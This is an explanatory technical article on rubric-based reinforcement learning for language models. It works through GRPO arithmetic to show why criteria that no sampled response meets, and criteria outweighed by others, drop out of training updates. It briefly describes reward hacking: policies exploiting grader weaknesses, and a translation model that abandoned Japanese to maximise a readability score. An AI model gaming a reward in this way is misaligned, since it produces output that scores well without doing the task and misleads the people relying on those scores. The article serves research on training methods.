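# Why reinforcement learning misses criteria that no sampled response satisfies, and how training can reach them

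## Rewards, rubrics and groups of sampled responses

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and a training program changes the model so that the higher-scoring responses become more likely. For a maths problem, the grader can compare the final answer with the correct one. Medical questions and essays often have no such answer key, so developers increasingly grade the responses with a rubric, which is a list of criteria with individual weights. A second language model checks each response against each criterion.

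*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. A seven-day-old infant, born at 26 weeks, has bloody stools, a swollen abdomen and a growing need for oxygen, and the question is which test to do first. The rubric has five criteria: the response should recognise a likely case of necrotizing enterocolitis (a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies), choose an abdominal X-ray, state that choice clearly as the final answer, describe what the X-ray might show, and explain why a quick, non-invasive test should come before endoscopy. After ordinary training of this kind, one model recognised the disease but chose endoscopy, so it met only one of the five criteria.

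Suppose that during training the model writes eight answers to this question and none of them describes what the X-ray might show. Even if that criterion has a large weight in the rubric, the training step changes the model exactly as it would without the criterion. This happens because of how training turns scores into changes in the model.

### The policy gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response and $\theta$ is the model's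 adjustable parameters. A complete response drawn during training is a sampled response, or rollout, and its reward $R(y)$ is the number the grader gives it.

Training aims to raise $J(\theta)$, the average reward over everything the policy might write. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

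The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. The formula multiplies this change by the reward and averages over responses sampled from the policy.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the gradient of the average reward in a few lines. The average reward is a sum, over all possible responses, of probability times reward, and only the probability depends on the policy's parameters. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own responses, which can be estimated from a few samples even though listing every possible response is impossible. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the grader can be a test suite, a person or another model.

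Estimating the average from complete sampled responses gives the algorithm REINFORCE, which *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) traces to Williams in 1992. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that later algorithms still optimize the same objective, whose two factors are a response's probability and its reward. A rubric affects only the reward, and the responses it grades are sampled from the policy.

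A gradient estimate from a few samples is noisy, and Lambert notes that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse, with most samples scoring exactly 0 or 1. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as a typical reward for the prompt, from each response's reward. The result is called the advantage. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to one and the baseline's effects, weighted by how often each response occurs, cancel out. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

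According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) dominated early large-scale training on human preferences. PPO gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make a prediction at every token even though the grader usually scores only the finished response.

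### GRPO, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation because it drops the second network and uses the responses to one prompt as baselines for one another. Xia and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with four responses and four criteria, two worth three points each and two worth one point each.

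| Response | C1 (3 points) | C2 (3 points) | C3 (1 point) | C4 (1 point) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | – | – | 6 | +1.61 |
| 2 | met | – | met | – | 4 | −0.23 |
| 3 | – | met | met | – | 4 | −0.23 |
| 4 | met | – | – | – | 3 | −1.15 |

The training program begins by sampling a group of responses from the current policy. The grader scores them, here at 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. The program subtracts the group's mean, 4.25, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 1.09:

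$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when every response scores the same. GRPO in its usual form then gives every token of a response that response's advantage, whereas PPO can give different tokens different credit. In response 2, the words that satisfied C1 and C3 therefore get the same −0.23 as the words that contributed nothing.

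Advantages within a group always sum to zero. Response 2 received half of the available points but becomes less likely because another response in its group scored higher. The same text would have had a positive advantage in a lower-scoring group. Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which applied GRPO at much larger scale, sampled 16, and Xia and colleagues sampled 8.

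GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how much a single batch can change the model. The program compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated the response. Once the ratio of the two has moved far enough in the desired direction, that token no longer contributes to the update.

Whether GRPO is the best algorithm is unsettled. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, cites one project in which PPO clearly outperformed GRPO and another that improved GRPO by removing the division by the standard deviation. According to the survey, the competing algorithms differ little in theory.

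### Drift, variety and the chance of a success

Left alone, a policy can chase reward into text that exploits the grader's weaknesses. Many training runs therefore charge it for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities:

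$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the two models match and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would hardly ever write, so it also discourages new behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and Lambert reports that many training recipes for reasoning models now do the same.

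Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For a single token it is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where the sum runs over the possible next tokens $v$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Researchers track the average over all token positions during training, and it tends to fall. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a collapse in which the model settles on a small set of reasoning paths. In GRPO, a low-entropy policy fills its group with near-copies of one response, so the grader has few differences to compare.

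A further measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses succeeds. If each response succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A behaviour that appears in one response out of a hundred has a pass@8 of about 8 per cent and a pass@64 of about 47 per cent. With $k = 1$ the measure is ordinary accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* raised pass@1 on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent by reinforcement learning alone. The two ends of the scale answer different questions, since pass@1 describes what a user will usually get and pass@k with a large $k$ describes what the model can produce at all. (The similar-looking pass^k, which Lambert mentions in connection with software agents, is about succeeding every time.)

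### How rubrics became rewards

*DeepSeek-R1*'s reasoning training graded responses with a set of rules, which compared mathematical answers with the known result, ran code against test cases and checked for the required format. Such rules are hard to fool, but they are available only where correctness can be tested mechanically. The older alternative is a reward model, a network trained on large numbers of human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. It works on any subject, but it reduces every aspect of quality to a single preference and can learn to reward superficial features such as length.

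Rubrics came out of evaluation. Wolfe argues in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that no single paper invented them, because researchers were already asking language models to grade other models' responses and gradually made the grading instructions more detailed. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 clinical conversations, each with its own rubric, and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion.

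HealthBench used its checklists to test models. A few months later, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of checklist as the reward in GRPO training. They needed far more rubrics than clinicians could write, so they had OpenAI models generate them from reference answers. The resulting datasets, RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, hold slightly over 20,000 prompts each. The instructions called for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and the models mostly stayed near the minimum, averaging 7.5.

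One RaR-Medicine prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The rubric follows, slightly condensed, with doses in milliequivalents (mEq).

| Criterion | Kind | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
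| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 4 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq before adjusting the dose | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis needing caution | Optional | 2 |
| Does not mention the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | −1 |

The last item is negative: a response that "meets" it loses a point. To turn the judge's verdicts into one number, Gunjal and colleagues take a weighted average,

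$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j(y)$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A rubric with one criterion, "the answer is correct", gives back the familiar right-or-wrong reward.

With negative weights, the formula can give a score above the maximum. A flawless response would score 22 out of 21 on the bicarbonate rubric. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by wording pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation") and giving each kind of criterion a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. Zhou and colleagues keep the negative points but divide by the total of the positive points only, so a bad enough response can score below zero.

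A response might correctly work out 780 mEq from the patient's data, then recommend giving all of it at once without any warning. The reference answer specifically warns against doing this. The response meets the first and fifth criteria but falls into the pitfall. It scores 7 of 22 points under Zhou and colleagues' rule and 1.7 of 5.3 under Gunjal and colleagues' fixed weights, or 0.32 in both cases. In GRPO, whether this response becomes more or less likely depends on the other responses in its group.

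Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and reported a relative gain of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench over training with a judge that marks each response from 1 to 10. In a follow-up comparison on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, the model scored 23.9 per cent when trained with the plain mark and 31.7 per cent when the judge could also see a reference answer, still without a rubric. Training with rubrics raised the score to 32.0 per cent when the rubrics were generated without reference answers and 35.9 per cent when they were generated with them. Much of the benefit evidently came from the expert knowledge in the reference answers rather than from the checklist format.

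The weights seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Training on only the essential criteria gave 34.9 per cent and training on full rubrics gave 37.2, but full rubrics without the category labels gave 38.8. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark, with no explicit weighted sum. They still see a case for the weighted sum, because it shows how much each criterion contributed to the mark.

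The method has spread quickly. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and trained a Llama model on them with GRPO, describing the reward as partial credit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys similar work, including projects that add rubrics to maths training to penalise bad reasoning behind a correct answer. But the credit is partial only across the whole rubric. In Xia and colleagues' training runs, the judge marks each criterion as present or not present, so a response that satisfies one part of a two-part criterion gets no credit for it.

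## Why a criterion that every response fails drops out of the update

A rubric reward is a weighted sum of verdicts on the criteria. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so each advantage is a sum with one term per criterion. If no response in the group meets a criterion, that criterion's term is zero.

### One term per criterion

Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if response $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\bar c_j$ be the fraction of the group that meets the criterion, and $W$ the sum of the weights. The reward of response $i$ is then $R_i = \sum_j w_j c_{ij}/W$. The group's mean reward is the same expression with $\bar c_j$ in place of $c_{ij}$, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$ gives

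$$A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\sum_j \frac{w_j}{W}\,\big(c_{ij}-\bar c_j\big)$$

In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive the same decomposition without dividing by $\sigma_R$, and use it to work out how much of a response's advantage comes from each criterion.

If every response fails criterion $j$, then $c_{ij}$ and $\bar c_j$ are both 0, and if every response meets it, both are 1. The bracket is zero in either case, whatever its weight. Xia and colleagues call a criterion "unexplored" if no response in the group satisfies it.

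In the paper's four-response example, the criteria have weights of 3, 3, 1 and 1, and no response meets C4. The table below shows how many points each criterion puts a response above or below the group's mean.

| Response | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | +1.75 | +1.61 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −1.50 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3 | −2.25 | +1.50 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
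| 4 | +0.75 | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.15 |

Three of the four responses meet C1, so the group's average on it is 0.75. A response that meets C1 gains 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 points on the group, and the one that misses it loses 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. Dividing the totals by the standard deviation of 1.09 points gives the advantages. (Both responses that meet C3 end up with negative advantages because of their other scores, which makes C3 a "suppressed criterion" in Xia and colleagues' terms.)

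Suppose the rubric's author now raises C4's weight from 1 to 100. The total weight goes from 8 to 107, so the first response's reward falls from 6/8 to 6/107, and the others fall in proportion. The distances from the mean shrink by a factor of 8/107, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, and the advantages are still +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. Reweighting, as *RuACT* (2026) points out, can shift emphasis among criteria on which the responses differ, but it can't create a difference where there is none. (The tiny constant that programmers add to the denominator makes the cancellation very slightly inexact.)

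Some training programs don't divide by the standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues leave this step out to keep groups with nearly equal rewards from getting disproportionate influence. The new weight then does have an effect, but a counterproductive one, because it multiplies every advantage by 8/107, or about 0.07. The model learns 13 times less from this prompt about C1, C2 and C3, and still learns nothing about C4.

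The weight matters once one response meets the criterion. If response 4 had also met C4 at its original weight of 1, its advantage would have risen from −1.15 to −0.58. At a weight of 100, its advantage would have been +1.73, and the advantage of response 1, previously the best in the group, would have dropped from +1.61 to −0.55.

More generally, a criterion's influence depends on how much its scores vary within the group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proves a formula for the correlation between one component of a reward and the advantage in very large groups. When the components are uncorrelated, this correlation equals the component's standard deviation divided by the total reward's. A criterion of weight $w$ that a fraction $p$ of responses meet has a standard deviation of $w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A criterion worth 10 points that 1 per cent of responses meet therefore has about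 the same influence as one worth 2 points that half of them meet.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the practical effect when they trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO tended to raise readability at the expense of accuracy. One Llama model stopped using Japanese characters and wrote simple English, which got a readability score of 0.99. To fix this, they normalise each reward separately before adding them up. This gives rare successes more influence, but it doesn't help with a criterion that no response meets, because the scores for that criterion don't vary. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), which also normalises each objective separately, sets the advantage to zero in that case.

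This applies to the scores that the judge records, which can be coarser than the real differences between responses. *RuACT* used a second model to grade responses on individual criteria from 0 to 1. It found some differences in quality for 29 per cent of the criteria that all eight responses had failed, and for 71 per cent of those that all eight had met. A judge that gave partial credit could recover some of this signal, but only for partial progress already in the samples. If the judge gives a single mark for the whole rubric, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best-performing setup, there are no separate terms to cancel, but the judge still can't favour one response for content that none of them has.

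### Exact and sampled gradients

If $p_j$ is the probability that a response meets criterion $j$, the policy's average reward is $\sum_j w_j p_j / W$, and its gradient contains the term $w_j \nabla_\theta p_j / W$ for each criterion. The logarithm identity behind the policy gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_j = p_j \;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;\big|\; y \text{ meets criterion } j\big]$$

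The expectation is the average direction that makes responses meeting the criterion more likely, and $p_j$ multiplies it. If one response in a hundred meets the criterion, the criterion's term in the exact gradient is small but not zero.

A training step uses an estimate based on $G$ sampled responses, and the criterion contributes to the estimate only if at least one response meets it. If each response meets the criterion with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^G$, by the pass@k formula.

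| Chance per response | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 64 | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance takes about $3/p$ samples. With $p$ at 1 per cent and groups of eight, 12 groups out of 13 teach the model nothing about the criterion. In the thirteenth, a lone success gets seven-eighths of the criterion's weight as a bonus, and each of the other responses loses one-eighth. Over very many groups these occasional large pushes average out to nearly the exact gradient. (Before the division by the standard deviation, they come to 7/8 of it, because the mean includes each response's own score.)

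Training runs usually sample few groups per prompt. Xia and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 64 prompts per step on a medical dataset of 15,658 prompts, so the run visited each prompt less than twice on average. If each response has a constant 1 per cent chance of meeting a criterion, then at eight responses per visit there is only about a one-in-eight chance that any response to that prompt meets it during the run.

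Applying the same $p$ to every criterion overstates how much extra sampling helps. *RuACT* reports further sampling from Qwen3-4B, before any training, on criteria that its first eight responses had all failed. Of these criteria, 17 per cent were satisfied by at least one of 32 new samples, and 21 per cent by at least one of 64. If every criterion had the same $p$, 17 per cent at 32 samples would imply 31 per cent at 64. The smaller gain suggests that a larger group of samples can reach a minority of these criteria, while most remain well out of reach.

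Larger groups can even make things worse up to a point. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy while missing a rare kind of correct answer. For a pass-or-fail reward, let $\mu$ be the probability of any correct response and $\tau$ that of the rare kind. The probability that a group of $N$ contains both successes and failures, but no example of the rare kind, is

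$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

If half of all responses are correct and 1 per cent are of the rare kind, the chance that a group changes the policy without including a rare response is 49 per cent for groups of 2, 92 per cent for groups of 8, 53 per cent for groups of 64 and 5 per cent for groups of 300. Very small groups often contain only successes or only failures, so they don't change the policy, and very large ones usually include the rare kind. The group sizes that are practical for developers lie in between.

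A related result predates GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the exact gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the reward varies little across the policy's responses, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. Their bound is

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

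where $V$ is the average reward for prompt $x$, $\sigma$ is the reward's standard deviation under the policy, $L$ is the length of the response and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. A similar bound holds for PPO. Since the theorem is about the exact gradient, perfect sampling wouldn't remove the problem. Adaptive optimisers, which rescale the gradient of a whole batch, don't remove it either, because the affected prompts still contribute next to nothing compared with the others.

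Razin and colleagues found many such prompts, with poor average rewards, in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus all proved inadequate. A short phase of supervised training on example answers worked better. On some datasets, examples for 1 per cent of the prompts were enough to reach 96 per cent of the reward obtained with examples for all of them.

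### How unsampled behaviour drifts

When a criterion drops out, its verdicts no longer affect the update. The behaviour it describes can still become more or less common, because the update changes the probabilities of other text and probabilities must sum to one.

At each position the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience is the Best Teacher*, work out how one sampled token $y_t$ with advantage $A$ pushes the logit $z_v$ of each token $v$, as part of the motivation for a method in which the model revises its best failed response:

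$$\frac{\partial\,\big(A\log \pi(y_t)\big)}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases}\big(1-\pi(y_t)\big)\,A & \text{if } v = y_t\\[2pt] -\pi(v)\,A & \text{if } v \neq y_t\end{cases}$$

A positive advantage raises the logit of the sampled token and lowers all the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse. The effect on probabilities is less simple, as an example with four possible next tokens shows. Token 4, which has a probability of 1 per cent, would begin the description of the X-ray findings that no response contains. Each column on the right shows the probabilities after one update with a step size of 1 and an advantage of plus or minus 1.

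| Token | Before | Token 1 rewarded | Token 1 penalised | Token 3 penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 74.0% | 43.9% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 30% | 18.4% | 44.2% | 26.2% |
| 3 | 9% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.82% | 1.10% | 0.65% |

Rewarding token 1 makes token 4 less likely. Penalising token 1 makes token 4 only slightly more likely, because 14 of the 16 percentage points that token 1 loses go to token 2. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that a penalty raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified policy with a few dominant tokens and a long tail of rare ones, in which the rare tokens together receive a negligible share of the freed probability.

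In the last column, penalising the unlikely token 3 raises token 4's logit a little, but it raises token 1's logit so much more that token 4 loses a third of its probability. Token 2 also becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026) describes this as a squeezing effect, in which a penalty on an unlikely token can lower almost every other probability and shift the difference to the most likely token. So penalising a model for failing doesn't necessarily make it more likely to sample the alternatives.

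Within a GRPO group, some of the pushes cancel. All the responses start from the same prompt, so they share one set of logits at the first token. Advantages sum to zero, so if every token counts equally in the update, the pushes on the logit of a first token that no response chose also sum to zero. That token's probability still changes because the chosen tokens' logits move. It falls if the rewarded responses began with the likelier tokens and rises if they began with the less likely ones. Once the responses diverge, they no longer share logits, and the pushes don't cancel this way.

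Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analyse what one update does to the total probability of all correct tokens at a single position. The sampled tokens can only raise it: rewarding correct tokens helps, and so does penalising wrong ones. The unsampled tokens contribute a further term, proportional to

$$S_R\,\big(Q_{\text{pos}}\,U_{\text{neg}} - Q_{\text{neg}}\,U_{\text{pos}}\big)$$

Here $Q_{\text{pos}}$ and $Q_{\text{neg}}$ are the total probabilities of correct and wrong tokens, and $U_{\text{pos}}$ and $U_{\text{neg}}$ are the sums of squared probabilities of the correct and wrong tokens that the group missed. $S_R$ is the net reward of the sampled tokens, weighted by their probabilities. When $S_R$ is positive, the update pushes every unsampled logit down, which does harm if the group missed correct tokens that had substantial probability. When $S_R$ is negative, the effect reverses.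 A token with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the $U$ terms on average, which shrinks as the number of samples $N$ grows.

Liu and colleagues simulated training with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. With small groups, some correct tokens lost probability even as the total probability of correct tokens grew. With very large groups, these losses disappeared. Plyusov and colleagues ran a similar simulation and measured how much of the initial correct probability belonged to tokens that stayed at or above their starting probability. Most of it did with small groups and with very large ones. Intermediate groups raised the total correct probability quickly but concentrated it on a subset of the correct tokens. Both simulations treat every token as a separate, adjustable number, so they show a mechanism but don't predict how large these losses will be in a real language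 model.

In a real network, prompts share parameters, so training on one prompt can help the model produce a missing behaviour on another. A model that learns to describe likely test findings on one prompt, where some response happened to do it, may start doing so on others. Experiments in *RuACT* suggest that this happens. They tracked 931 criteria, from 331 training prompts, that all of Qwen3-4B's sampled responses failed at the start. After 200 steps of ordinary GRPO, 35 per cent of these criteria were met by at least one of eight new responses, and the rest were still unmet. Chance in resampling explains only part of the improvement, since the untrained model met just 17 per cent of such criteria with four times as many attempts.

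### Penalties that no response triggers

The same algebra applies to criteria with negative weights. The bicarbonate rubric deducts a point from a response that doesn't mention the risks of correcting the patient's acidosis too fast. If all eight responses mention the risks, none loses a point and the criterion's term is zero. If all eight omit them, each response's reward and the group's mean both fall by one point, so the term is again zero and the penalty has no effect on the update.

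Rewording the pitfall as a virtue ("mentions the risks"), as Xia and colleagues do for their training data, doesn't help. It replaces $c_{ij}$ with $1-c_{ij}$ and reverses the sign of the weight, so the product $w_j(c_{ij}-\bar c_j)$ stays the same. Only the label changes. A pitfall that no response falls into becomes a criterion that every response meets, and one that every response falls into becomes an unexplored criterion.

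The same sampling arithmetic applies to rare mistakes. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one response out of a thousand. A group of eight responses will include it less than 1 per cent of the time, so training will rarely penalise it, but if a million users asked the same question, about a thousand would receive it. Penalties for other mistakes can also make the advice more or less likely. A KL penalty limits this drift, but it doesn't push the model to give the advice less often if the reference model gives it at the same rate.

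### Rising rewards can hide the gap

With a pass-or-fail reward, a criterion that every response fails gives the whole group a reward of zero, so every advantage is also zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of training, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call such prompts "inert training data" in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. This is a serious problem for hard maths questions, but it is easy to detect, because the prompt's reward stays at zero and a program can count the groups whose rewards are all equal. The software that Liu and colleagues use also discards such groups before the update.

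With a rubric, a criterion can go unmet without triggering that alarm. In the four-response example, the rewards differ and the advantages are large, so the policy can still learn to meet C1, C2 and C3. If it learns to meet all three every time, the average score rises from 4.25 to 7 out of 8, and the learning curve looks healthy even though no response has ever met C4. Once every response scores 7, the advantages are zero and the prompt looks nearly finished.

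A check for collapsed groups would therefore find mostly high-scoring ones. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which alternates between training a policy and rewriting its rubric, reports equal rewards in 24.5 per cent of 32,653 groups. Almost all of these came from rubrics whose criteria every response already met, rather than from rubrics that rejected every response. This suggests monitoring the spread of scores within a group rather than their average. But the spread is still too coarse to detect unexplored criteria, because every response in a group can fail C4 while the total scores vary widely. Detecting such criteria requires a separate count for each one.

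Xia and colleagues counted the prompts with at least one unexplored criterion. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score by 4.2 points on their medical test set and 6.8 points on their science test set, while the share of these prompts fell by 3.8 and 6.0 percentage points. In the last hundred training steps, most groups in both subjects still had at least one such criterion.

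## How often criteria go unmet in medical and science training

Xia and colleagues counted unexplored criteria in the groups of responses that GRPO sampled during training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the medical prompts in RaR-Medicine and, in separate runs, on the science prompts in RaR-Science. Each of the four runs lasted 400 steps, with eight responses per prompt and Qwen3-32B as the judge.

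In every run and at every stage, between 70.1 and 91.9 per cent of prompts had at least one unexplored criterion. Those prompts averaged 2.17 to 3.82 unexplored criteria each, in rubrics that typically contain seven or eight. The larger model generally did better, especially in science, but training made little difference. For the 4B model in science, the share of affected prompts fell from 73.5 per cent in the first hundred steps to 70.1 per cent in the last hundred. For the 1.7B model in medicine, it stayed at about 91 per cent throughout.

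A medical run visits each prompt less than twice on average, so even in the last hundred steps the model had trained on a given prompt about once. A flat rate of unmet criteria therefore mostly reflects how little the model carried over from other prompts, and doesn't mean that the same criteria stayed unmet.

The choice of prompts raised these rates. Before training, Xia and colleagues removed the prompts on which a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored above 0.9. This left 17,594 medical and 12,239 science prompts for training and testing, out of just over 20,000 in each dataset. The removed prompts must have had few unmet criteria, but even if they had none, including them would leave the 4B model's rate in science above 40 per cent.

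*RuACT* reports a second count, by individual criterion instead of by prompt, for Qwen3-4B on 17,926 medical prompts. All eight responses failed the criterion in 25.19 per cent of 122,768 observations and met it in another 35.69 per cent. Only the remaining 39 per cent could affect the update, and this share hardly changed during training.

The two counts are compatible. If each of 7.5 criteria had an independent one-in-four chance of going unmet, 88 per cent of prompts would have at least one unmet criterion. Failures tend to cluster, which lowers the figure. *RuACT* found that 75 per cent of groups had at least one criterion that every response failed and at least one that every response met.

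This result does not appear to depend on language models having written the rubrics, as they did in both studies. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, found much the same with criteria written by people. They sampled responses from two untrained models to 1,300 prompts, drawn from HealthBench and their own collection of questions about images. Between 20 and 33 per cent of the criteria were met by no response, and 17 to 26 per cent were met by every response. The criteria's weights were almost unrelated to how much the verdicts varied, and about half of the highest-weighted criteria had no effect on the update.

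The result held when Xia and colleagues had three models grade the same Qwen3-4B responses to 64 medical test prompts. The share of prompts with unexplored criteria was 81 per cent with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 75 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 88 per cent with GPT-5.6-luna. With so few prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. The comparison covers only these totals, so the judges may have disagreed about which criteria were unmet.

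### Suppressed criteria

A criterion can also fail to teach the model anything useful when some responses do meet it. Let $S_j$ be the set of responses in a group that meet criterion $j$, and $G$ the size of the group. Xia and colleagues call the criterion suppressed if $S_j$ is not empty and

$$\sum_{i\in S_j} A_i < 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Big(\sum_{i\in S_j} A_i = 0 \ \text{ and }\ |S_j|\le \tfrac{G}{2}\Big)$$

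In the first case, training on balance makes responses that meet the criterion less likely. In the second, at most half of the responses in the group meet the criterion, and training on balance makes them neither more nor less likely.

In the four-response example, responses 2 and 3 meet C3, which is worth one point. Each has an advantage of −0.23, and because the sum is negative (−0.46), training suppresses C3. If C3 were the only criterion, both responses would have an advantage of +1.

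A little algebra shows where the minus sign comes from. With rewards measured in points, the sum of advantages over the responses that meet criterion $j$ is

$$\sum_{i\in S_j} A_i = \frac{G}{\sigma_R}\Big[\,w_j\,\bar c_j(1-\bar c_j) + \sum_{k\neq j} w_k\,\operatorname{Cov}(c_j,c_k)\Big]$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}(c_j,c_k)$ is the covariance of two criteria's verdicts within the group. It is negative when responses that meet one criterion tend to miss the other. The first term in the bracket is the criterion's own contribution, and it is positive whenever the responses differ on that criterion. A criterion with a negative sum must therefore be one whose successes tend to occur in responses that miss other, usually weightier, criteria.

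C3's own contribution is 0.25. Its covariance with C1 is −0.125, because the only response that misses C1 is one of the two that meet C3. Multiplying this by C1's three points gives −0.375. The covariances with C2 and C4 are zero, so the sum in brackets is −0.125, and multiplying by 4/1.09 gives −0.46. Criteria with small weights are the most easily outweighed in this way, because their own contribution is small.

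Half of the group already satisfies C3, so exploration is not the problem. The program loses this information when it adds the scores together. Every token gets the response's total advantage, so the words that satisfied C3 can get credit with the wrong sign, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Sampling more responses would even out chance overlaps, but it wouldn't help if meeting one criterion makes the model more likely to miss another.

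In medicine, 25.3 to 29.9 per cent of prompts had at least one suppressed criterion, compared with 5.7 to 8.1 per cent in science. These prompts averaged slightly more than one each. Across the three judges, the share ranged from 25 to 34 per cent on the 64 medical prompts. One plausible reason for the lower share in science is that the criteria for a science problem often follow from the same correct derivation, so responses tend to meet or miss them together.

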